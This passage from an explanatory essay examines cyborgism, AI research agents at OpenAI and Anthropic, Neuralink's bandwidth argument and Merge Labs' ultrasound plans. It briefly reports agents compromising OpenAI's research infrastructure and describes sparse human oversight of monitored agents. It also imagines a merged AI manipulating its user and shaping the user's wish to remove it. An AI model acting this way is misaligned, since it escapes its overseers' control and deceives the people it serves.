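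The method might not help enough to matter. Most of the evidence for it was anecdotal, and janus conceded that GPT-3 had been too weak to contribute much to alignment research directly. The benefits were indirect. For example, janus says they learned from long sessions with the model in 2020 that it reasons better when it writes out its steps, about two years before this was widely known.

A reader of the post raised Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a job. If a machine instantly does a fraction *p* of the work, the whole job gets at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, so handing over half the work at best doubles the speed. The reader would have been very surprised if cyborgism made research even 50 per cent faster, which would require handing over a third of the work. Since a person has to read and choose at every paragraph, that scepticism seems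 reasonable for routine work. The objection matters less if the method leads people to ideas they would never have had, which is what Kees and janus were really hoping for.

Work on the method might also advance AI directly. Kees and janus compared this to making a missile more accurate. Better shaping helps up to a point, but a computer that corrects the missile's course helps much more, and the missile itself then pursues a target. Tools for steering language models could lead to the same step, because every choice in a Loom session records a human judgement about where the text should go. Developers could train a model on those records to make the choices itself, which would mean that researchers trying to avoid building agents had collected data for building one.

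Kees and janus worried most that anyone building more powerful AI could use the same tools. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use products, restricting access if necessary, and abandoning the project if the risk grew too large. They admitted that these barriers would probably work best where the tools were least useful. In practice, an early version of Loom was open source, and Kees and Vanhanen also released Pantheon's code, because they expected it to do little harm.

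### Who is steering?

In the comments, another reader raised what they considered the most fundamental objection, that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. *Cyborgism* says that being the strongest part of the system isn't enough for control, and that the person must be "the only one steering". The person who replied in the thread agreed that the question was critical and said the whole point of the project was to find systems in which people stay fully in control. Kees and janus also acknowledged in the post that researchers might build systems in which the human wasn't the source of agency, because nobody had defined agency precisely enough to rule this out. These answers make the steering premise a goal of the research and give no reason yet to believe it.

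Janus's own experience shows why the question is difficult. Before Loom existed, janus was writing a story with GPT-3 when a character began to describe a "Loom of Time" for weaving together possible histories. Janus steered the story towards it, and one branch produced an operating manual for the device. Janus already wanted a branching interface and had been selecting passages that fitted their interests, so in a sense they had led the story there. But they hadn't chosen or foreseen the manual, and it described an idea that they then built. Janus also expected the purpose of almost any session to change during it, which could happen whether a person was discovering what they wanted or being led by the text.

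One user described no longer feeling a barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing a game controller. Janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it, because they thought a good interface should be invisible. Janus added that seeing several continuations at once weakens the emotional pull of each, because each looks arbitrary. Still, when people stop noticing an interface, it is harder for them to tell which ideas were theirs.

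Experimenters could test part of this by giving two people the same opening and opposite aims, then asking outside readers whether each text matched its author's aim. If the two texts came out much the same, the writers' choices weren't steering the model. It would be harder to find out whether the model had changed what people wanted, but experimenters could record people's aims before and after, and compare any changes with those in people who had worked on the same problem alone.

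The method does better at letting people refuse or undo what the model does. A user can reject every continuation, return to an earlier branch or close the program, although none of this undoes a change in their own thinking. The method offers no protection once AI can supply its own goals and coherence, and Kees and janus didn't claim that it would. Any lasting protection would have to come from the alignment research that the method produced.

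### The laboratories chose agents

Cyborgism remained a small project. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction that Kees co-wrote, two training programmes for AI safety researchers took it up that year. By 2024 the Pantheon developers mostly expected to move on to other work. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page is still a stub. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Loom has 1,347 stars according to SourcePulse's *loom by socketteer*, a modest number for a five-year-old tool.

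Meanwhile, the large AI companies built the research agents that Kees and janus had warned against. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. Some of these would take an experienced researcher days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

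Anthropic reported its own figures later that month. It rates its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude either led or "collaborated", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, in more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

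The companies produced these figures themselves, and there is no standard method for doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a poll reported in gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they otherwise would. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers.

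People still steer language models, but less often. Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, whereas janus intervened about once a paragraph. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. But a plan for weeks of work may fit on a page, so that share is weak evidence about who decides.

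In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect, and people reviewed only about 50 of the most serious cases a week. No staff could read that much output the way janus read GPT-3's. Even with agents, people have become the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into Amdahl's law when human reviewers couldn't keep up with the code Claude wrote.

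### Refuted, or only passed over?

The companies' figures don't compare research agents with a person steering a base model, so they can't show that cyborgism fails. Companies also had commercial reasons to prefer agents, regardless of how well cyborgism worked. The lack of interest among alignment researchers is stronger evidence against it. They were the intended users and could try an early version of Loom for free, but few seem to have kept using it. This isn't conclusive, because base models were weak in 2023 and the tools took practice, but it suggests that the method wasn't worth the effort for most people.

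Models may be overtaking people at choosing the next step, which is the job cyborgism gave to the person. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that people took in research sessions with the steps its models would have chosen. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The result depends heavily on how Anthropic selected the sessions and judged the steps.

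Agents may also be able to do some alignment research themselves. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports an Anthropic study of how well a weaker AI can train a stronger one. The study measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers each method closed. Human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, and nine copies of Claude closed 97 per cent in five. The source is a brief news report of the company's own result, and the problem had a clear score. Kees and janus were more interested in problems that nobody yet knew how to state, where it is hard to tell whether an agent has succeeded.

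Kees and janus's warning about agents has held up better than their method. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. When the company described its progress that September, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kees and janus also expected agents to become really useful only shortly before they became an existential threat. Agents are now useful, but nobody knows whether they will soon become an existential threat.

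An alignment researcher could still choose to steer a base model by hand, but doing so would not stop anyone else from running agents. This is why Kees and janus made their forecast of lost control conditional on people failing to coordinate.

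## Neuralink and the argument from bandwidth

Janus steered GPT-3 by typing half a sentence at a time and choosing between paragraphs. Most of the work was reading, but Elon Musk worries that typing and speaking are too slow for people to stay joined to AI. This is his long-term reason for founding Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. If he is right, a faster link would give people a reason to believe the steering premise.

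### A third layer

The blogger Tim Urban set out the argument in 2017, after long conversations with Musk, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People are already cyborgs. Phones and computers give them abilities that no unaided brain has, and Musk compares leaving a phone behind to missing a limb.
2. The link between person and device is slow, especially from the person to the device. Musk calls it a "tiny straw" and complains that people have gone from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs.
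3. If the link stays slow, AI will act without people because they take too long to talk to.
4. The more separate an AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people.
5. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, so it would no longer be separate.

Musk describes the brain as having two layers, the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which reasons. He counts digital devices as a "tertiary layer" outside the skull. With a good enough implant, he thinks, an AI running in the cloud would feel as much a part of someone as their own reasoning does. When the AI solved a problem, the person would say "I got it", just as people say "I'm hungry" without attributing the hunger to their limbic system.

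The argument also has a political side. Musk expected AI to far surpass people, and he feared that it might go rogue or be monopolised by a small group. He wanted billions of people to have their own AI extensions and make decisions about the future together. No single person could then dominate, much as one Superman is less of a threat if everyone else comes from Krypton too. The alternative he saw was to be left behind "like a pet", which is close to what Butler predicted in 1863, and Musk added that life as a house cat would be a good outcome.

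Urban doubted that an implant would be enough, since computers would still think much faster than people. Musk conceded that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but said it was "directionally correct". He also thought the order of events mattered a lot, because people would have to merge with AI before superintelligence had advanced too far.

### From electrode to cursor

Neuralink's N1 implant replaces a small piece of skull. A surgical robot inserts 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which a nearby electrode can detect. The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer, where a program called a decoder turns them into cursor movements.

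The decoder has to learn what the spikes mean for each person. A simple version would work like this:

1. A target appears on the screen, and the participant tries to move a paralysed hand towards it.
2. The electrodes record how often nearby neurons fire. One neuron may fire faster when the participant means to go right, another when they mean to go up, and most respond to a mixture of directions.
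3. The software knows where the target was, so it can look for a rule that connects the firing to the intended direction. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the recent firing rates at each electrode, the cursor's horizontal speed is *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, with the weights *w* chosen to fit the recorded attempts as closely as possible. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed.
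4. When the participant uses the computer normally, the software doesn't know the target. It applies the same weights to new firing rates and moves the cursor accordingly.

Steps 1 to 3 are the calibration. Neuralink says that participants stop thinking about the hand within minutes, and that the cursor goes where they want.

The signals change over time, partly because the electrodes shift slightly, so an accurate decoder may become inaccurate within days. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week on recalibration, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 Neuralink announced software trained in advance on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. It looks for recurring patterns in the signals, without requiring a record of what the person was trying to do at each moment, and gives the decoder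 a steadier version of the signals. For some participants this cut calibration to about ten minutes a week. In one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration.

Neuralink has also tried a "teleporting" cursor, which jumps straight to the object the software thinks the participant is aiming at. This saves time because the software guesses more of what the participant wants, but the participant then has to catch the wrong guesses.

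### How to count the bits

Researchers usually test cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up, the participant clicks it, and another lights up. The usual formula for the achieved bit rate is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*) / *t*

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* the number of correct clicks, *E* the number of wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. If *E* is larger than *C*, the rate counts as zero. The logarithm is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to single out one square. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting mistakes, which is why it subtracts 1 from *N*. Each wrong click cancels a right one because the user would have to spend another click undoing it.

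Suppose someone has a grid of 30 by 30 squares and makes 52 correct clicks and three wrong ones in a minute. Then *N* is 900, log₂ 899 is about 9.81, and

*B* = 9.81 × (52 − 3) / 60 ≈ 8.0 bits per second.

That was the best rate Neuralink (2024) reported for its first participant. It amounts to one net correct click every 1.2 seconds.

The score depends heavily on the test. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, but *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 4.8 to 6.4 on a different pointing task. The grid also gives full credit for choosing a square that the computer has already picked out. A participant who scores 8 bits per second is following the computer's instructions quickly and accurately. That is a good test of a pointing device, but the score is weak evidence of how fast the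 same person could tell an AI something it didn't know.

### What patients have done with the implant

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the shoulders down in a diving accident, received the first implant in January 2024. He reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study had reached between 1.4 and 3.7 with an earlier, wired system, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

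In the weeks after surgery, many of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain tissue. He put the figure at 85 per cent, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His bit rate fell, but Fierce Biotech reported that his performance rose above its early level after engineers made the software more sensitive. For the second participant, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, surgeons reduced the brain's movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain. The company saw no thread retraction in this participant, but only about 39 per cent of his electrodes were working.

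Arbaugh's recovery casts some doubt on the idea that more electrodes mean faster communication. He still reached 8.0 bits per second when, by Musk's estimate, only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were working, or at most about 150. The best score since then is 11.32, from a participant known as P15. The comparison is rough because these are different people and the software has improved. In 2024 Musk predicted gains of orders of magnitude in the years ahead, but the record rose by about 40 per cent in roughly two and a half years.

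Neuralink had 21 participants by late January 2026. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that he used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. Other participants typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, adds that signals had improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh. In November, Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) put the number of participants at more than 30, a figure that also came from the company.

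A separate trial, VOICE, aims to restore speech by decoding the words a person is trying to say. One participant produced 75 words a minute in his first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a Russian news report. Engineers then spent 72 hours at the home of a participant whom ALS had left unable to move or speak, and connected his implant to Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI. He could silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok would take over the computer to carry it out. He also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these are prototypes tested on one person and that Neuralink has published no figures on their accuracy or reliability.

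As of January, Neuralink said it had recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the company and covers few people, most of whom had used the implant only briefly. BrainGate, an older research implant, has a longer record. Mass General reports 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among 14 participants followed until the end of 2021. None of the 12 people enrolled for more than a year had an event in their first year that killed them, left them with a permanently worse disability or required surgeons to remove the device.

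Nearly all the performance figures come from Neuralink too, but patients can benefit without record performance. Arbaugh most often used his implant for six to eight hours a day. A trial participant described in Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* used to operate an iPad with a stick in his mouth, which made his jaw sore. Even a fairly slow cursor would have been a large improvement for him.

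### What Neuralink has only planned

None of the results so far come from healthy users. In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied that this would not happen. The forecast period is not quite over, but Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials only for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment.

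The US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a larger trial, called LINK, in November 2026. Neuralink describes it as the first pivotal trial in the US for an implantable BCI, meaning a trial whose results could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS may be eligible, but the announcement did not include the number of participants or an end date. The implant remains experimental, and success in LINK would not by itself put it on the market, even for patients.

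At the end of 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Threads would pass through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to remove part of it. This might make the operation quicker and safer, but it doesn't show that a healthy person would benefit from it.

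The merge would also require the implant to write to the brain, but Neuralink's human trials have only read from it. The company's first planned writing device, Blindsight, would restore some vision by stimulating the visual cortex. Neuralink has implanted a visual prosthesis in a blind cat named Kaya. In November 2026 Musk said Blindsight was ready from an engineering standpoint and waiting for regulators to permit human tests. Creating spots of light would be far simpler than delivering an AI's reasoning in a form that felt like the user's own.

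### Ten bits per second

Musk assumes that the brain could output much more information than the fingers can convey. Zheng and Meister tested that assumption in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024, later published in *Neuron*) by estimating how much information people process in various tasks.

An expert typist can write about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Movements that don't change the text, such as yawns or small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys, don't count. By the same method, a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute is about 13 bits per second. Neuralink's speech participant, at 75 words a minute, would be sending about six.

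Typing and talking both involve muscles, so they can't show whether the brain could work faster without them. Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled its order. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in almost 18 bits per second.

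The senses deliver far more information than people act on. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and six million cones together can transmit about 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one part in a hundred million of what reaches their eyes.

The tasks Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so their figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but this imprecision doesn't affect their conclusion. A home internet connection carries around 100 million bits per second. If an implant somehow let people communicate at 1,000 bits per second, roughly a hundred times their present rate, the connection would still be about 100,000 times faster. Musk's worry that AI won't wait for slow humans would still apply to people with the implant.

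The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's inner life is much richer than one can express. People could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and say he might as well use a telephone. A chart in Urban's earlier essay, based on data from the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, gave a similar figure of 30 bits per second for human thinking.

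The suggestion that voice control would be enough for most paralysed people goes too far. Arbaugh can speak and still chose to spend much of his day using the implant. Dictation works poorly for drawing or fast games, and it isn't private. But this supports the implant as a replacement for lost hand function, which healthy people don't need.

### What else a wire could carry

Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, so a defender of Neuralink can reply that they missed thoughts that never reach behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that their survey leaves room for a faster stream of inner plans or meanings, whose size nobody has measured. The cube and card results suggest this stream isn't large, since those competitors didn't need to move quickly while memorising. Jiang also argues that a brain that evolved to run a body may never have needed intentions that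 form hundreds of times faster than the body can act. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but brain rhythms kept much the same timing, possibly because brains had to stay in step with muscles. This evolutionary argument is suggestive, but it can't set a limit on how fast intentions form.

A better reply is that an implant could read many signals at once without waiting for the person to put anything into words. Zheng and Meister's own figures make this plausible, because a single neuron in the cortex can carry about ten bits per second, as much as a whole person expresses through behaviour. Jiang expects implants with more electrodes to pick up attention, fatigue, emotion, errors the person has noticed and words they are considering. The AI could then receive far more than ten bits per second from the brain.

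However, most of those signals are not decisions. A person may consider a word and reject it, or prepare a movement and cancel it. For example, someone angry at a colleague might half compose an insulting reply in their head. If the AI sends it at once, communication is fast, but the person loses control over what they send. If the AI asks first, communication slows to the speed at which the person can read the draft and decide. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person has selected and confirmed, and expects confirmation to become the limit on speed as decoding improves. The undecided signals might still help an AI learn what its user wants.

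Neuralink's speech trial shows the trade-off on a small scale. Participants used to press a physical button to start and stop decoding. The new prototype detects from brain activity when they intend to speak, which helps people who are losing their last movements to disease. But the software now determines whether they meant to speak, and a mistake could reveal a private thought.

Rival companies report much higher rates, but these measure the capacity of the device rather than how much information a person has to send. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant on the company's own benchmark. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics himself describes perception and behaviour as consistently limited to less than 50 bits per second.

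Writing to the brain could matter more than reading from it, if it let people absorb knowledge from an AI. Urban imagined looking up a fact and just knowing it, or downloading *Moby Dick* and having opinions about it. Ramez Naam, a technologist he consulted, thought the second was a very long way off, if it ever happened. Jiang says practical skills would be especially hard to install. A pianist's skill depends on the strength and reach of particular hands and on years of correcting errors by ear, so copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else wouldn't make that person a pianist. Brain stimulation might speed up practice, though. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly to the brain.

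### Bostrom's earlier objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated much of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, two years before Musk founded Neuralink. He doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence, or that many healthy people would want them soon.

Bostrom first objected that implanting electrodes in the brain is risky, because they can move, cause bleeding or infection, and impair thinking. A paralysed person may reasonably accept those risks to use a computer again, but a healthy person would need a large benefit that they couldn't get more safely. Arbaugh's threads did move, though without reported injury. Neuralink's low count of complications answers part of this objection, and automated surgery might answer more of it, but the question of what a healthy person would gain remains.

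Bostrom thought people would gain little from brain implants, because their eyes and hands already give them most of the same benefits, including access to the internet. He put the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at finding meaning in what it receives. Zheng and Meister's estimate for the optic nerve is higher, at up to 100 million. At either rate, an AI can show people far more on a screen than they can make sense of.

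His main objection was that the brain itself is the slow part. Extra data would not speed up thinking unless the neural machinery that interprets it also improved, and that machinery is most of the brain. Replacing it would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which could run just as well outside the skull. Musk's "tertiary layer" has the same problem. If the AI in the cloud does the difficult thinking, the ability belongs to the AI, and a higher-bandwidth connection to the person adds little to it.

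Bostrom also considered the more hopeful possibility that a brain might gradually learn to use an implant as it learns to use a new sense or tool. Participants' growing fluency with a cursor fits that idea. But they can see and correct what the cursor does, and learning to judge the work of a mind much better than one's own would be harder.

### Would the AI be yours?

Even if Neuralink overcame all these limits and built a link as fast as Musk wants, his argument would still have to show that an AI closely connected to a person will do what that person wants, which more bandwidth doesn't ensure. An intruder in a company's computers may have an excellent connection to them without sharing the company's goals. A fast link would let a well-behaved AI follow its user's wishes more closely, but it would also let a badly behaved one influence its user more effectively. Urban himself warned that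 a hacker might use an implant to change a person's vote without their knowing.

A slow link can also carry good instructions. "Book the cheapest train to Leeds before noon" contains about 45 bits and takes a few seconds to say, but an assistant might take dozens of steps to carry it out. Whether the person gets the right ticket depends on how well the assistant understands the request and whether it does as asked. In Neuralink's Grok demonstration, the participant likewise gives a short order and a separate AI operates the computer. This is a remarkable gain in independence for a man who can neither move nor speak, but his relationship to Grok is the same as anyone's to an assistant on a phone. Even in this demonstration, the closest Neuralink has come to a merge, the AI remains what Musk calls "other".

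Musk answers by comparing an AI layer's relation to the cortex with the cortex's relation to the limbic system. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet a good deal of its activity goes toward getting the food, comfort and company that the limbic system drives us to seek. An AI layer might serve the cortex in the same way. The comparison deserves to be taken seriously because a less intelligent part of the brain really does set many of the brain's goals.

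But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, in a body that both need to survive. An AI in a data centre would be trained by a company and would keep running if its user died. The cortex also doesn't always serve the older drives. People diet, and they use contraception to avoid having the children that sex evolved to produce. Urban looked forward to implants that would help the cortex win such conflicts, for example by supplying the pleasure of chocolate cake without the cake. An AI that treated the cortex in the same way could give people the feeling of getting what they wanted while it pursued something else.

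A person also could not easily leave such an arrangement. Zheng and Meister point out that the main companies behind earlier retinal implants went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Those patients lost the use of a device. Someone whose AI had come to feel like part of their own mind would first have to want it removed, and the AI would influence that desire.

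## Altman's merge and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believes the merge of humans and AI has already begun, with software strongly influencing what people feel and think. He set out this view in a short 2017 essay. In January 2026, he and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, a company that aims to connect brains to AI with ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of Neuralink's electrodes.

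### The 2017 essay

Altman, in *The Merge*, wrote that people and machines had been merging for a few years and that few had noticed, because gradual processes are hard to notice. Phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. People in turn improved the algorithms and used computers to design better chips. Altman called this co-evolution and thought it probably couldn't be stopped. His case for a merge goes roughly like this:

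1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are.
2. If two species both want to be the dominant one, and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. Humans and AI could avoid this conflict by forming one team whose members all care about each other's well-being.
4. So a merge is probably the best case.

Otherwise, he guessed, people would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed once the system is running.

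The third step assumes most of what Altman needs to show. Joining two groups doesn't make them care about each other, and humans have fought many wars despite being one species. An AI that cared about people would be fairly safe even if nobody merged with it. In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) replied that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them.

Altman's own examples also count against the steering premise. He wrote that the algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to, and that he found them very hard to resist. He had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to fight it. In his account, if the merge has begun, software has so far steered people a good deal, towards goals that companies set and users find hard to refuse.

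Hudson was fairly sure that the merge hadn't begun, but the philosopher Émile Torres, one of Altman's harshest critics, thinks it has. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres worries about students who rely on chatbots even for simple thinking and might experience losing them as a kind of reversible brain damage. Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. That is weak evidence of how common this is, since the students could all have had the same few classmates in mind.

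Altman wrote that the merge could take very different forms. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or they could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". The friendship version doesn't support the safety argument, because the chatbot remains a separate AI that a company trains and runs. Uploading, or transferring a person's mind to a computer, is the other extreme. Altman doesn't mention it in the essay, but Torres quotes a 2016 interview in *The New Yorker* in which he called uploading "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Torres also reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

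### A company with a horizon of decades

Three of Merge's founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, develops ways to image and control cells deep inside the body without light. Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo helped found Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound devices for the brain. Altman's other two co-founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, come from Tools for Humanity, which runs an identity-verification project that he backs.

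Merge raised $252 million in its first funding round from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI was reportedly the largest investor, according to Built In's *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*.

The founders' public case for the company has little to do with protecting people from AI. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, an interview with all of them except Altman, Blania says he wants people to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and creative and to understand more. He considers a device that allows this as important as human-level AI, because it would make the technology meaningful to people. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports the company from outside, comes closer to an argument about control. It contends that people will struggle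 to keep a collective grasp on the world without further breakthroughs, and that a faster fusion of people and machines will be one of them. Bostrom's objection to implants applies here too, because a new channel into the brain wouldn't by itself improve anyone's grasp, although understanding what AI is doing would certainly help people steer it.

Merge also says it thinks "in decades rather than years", according to the Observer, while Torres notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all predict superintelligence within five years. If both forecasts are right, the merge will arrive long after the AI it was supposed to make safe. AI may speed up the research, as OpenAI expects, but even if it designed a perfect device tomorrow, researchers would have to follow users for years to learn whether long-term use harms them.

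### Reading the brain with sound

Ultrasound imaging of brain activity, known as functional ultrasound, doesn't detect neurons' electrical signals. It follows the blood that supplies them:

1. A probe sends out pulses of sound too high to hear. They scatter off whatever they meet, and the time an echo takes to return gives the depth it came from.
2. Still tissue returns nearly the same echo each time, but moving blood does not, so software can remove the unchanging part and keep the blood. Movement also shifts the pitch of the echo by Δ*f* = 2*fv*/*c*, where *f* is the frequency of the sound, *v* the speed of the blood towards the probe and *c* the speed of sound, about 1,540 metres per second. At 15 million cycles per second (15 MHz), blood moving at 5 millimetres per second shifts the pitch by about 100 cycles.
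3. Busy neurons draw more blood to their surroundings, so a map of changes in blood volume is also a rough map of activity.
4. A decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which intentions, much as Neuralink's decoder does with spikes.

The review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives the resolution as about 100 micrometres, a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons. The scanner can produce a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood takes one to two seconds to respond. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the method blurs together everything a neuron does over those one to two seconds.

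Blood flow across the whole brain might reveal a lot about someone's mood or attention, and the delay matters less there because both change slowly. But a person moving a cursor would see each correction take effect a second or two late. A device that could distinguish eight intended directions without error once every two seconds would convey log₂ 8 / 2 = 1.5 bits per second, compared with the 8 bits per second that Neuralink's first participant reached.

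Norman says that ultrasound can image most or all of the brain and still resolve 100 micrometres. It's hard to do both because fine resolution requires high frequencies, which soft tissue absorbs quickly. An ordinary ultrasound image can't show details much smaller than the wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency, so resolving 100 micrometres requires about 15 MHz. Soft tissue absorbs very roughly half a decibel per centimetre for each megahertz. At 15 MHz, sound travelling 5 centimetres into the tissue and back would lose 75 decibels, leaving about one part in 30 million of its energy. At 3 MHz, about one part in 30 would remain, but the wavelength would be half a millimetre.

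These figures leave out the skull, which weakens and distorts the sound further. Aleph, another start-up in this field, acknowledges that the best results so far came from people or animals with part of the skull removed. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents what the company believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made through an intact skull with the help of tiny bubbles. The image shows where the vessels are, but Aleph has not yet shown that it can follow brain activity in the same way. The company has released its data and software, so other researchers can check the result.

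Core Memory reports that Merge's first device might sit on the dura, beneath the skull, and that an external device might follow some day. Merge promises to avoid implants into brain tissue, but placing a device on the dura would still require surgery.

### What engineered molecules could add

Merge's solution to the slow blood signal is to put proteins in the brain that directly indicate what neurons are doing. Norman describes them as "molecular reporters" that ultrasound could detect much more accurately than it detects anything in the brain now.

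The company hasn't said which proteins it will use. One obvious candidate is the gas vesicle, a hollow protein shell that some aquatic microbes make to float. The gas inside scatters sound strongly, so a cell full of these shells stands out in an ultrasound image. If bioengineers built a shell whose echo changed when calcium flowed into a firing neuron, ultrasound could detect the firing without waiting for blood flow to change. Sound takes only about 65 microseconds to travel 5 centimetres and back, so the protein's chemistry would limit the speed of detection.

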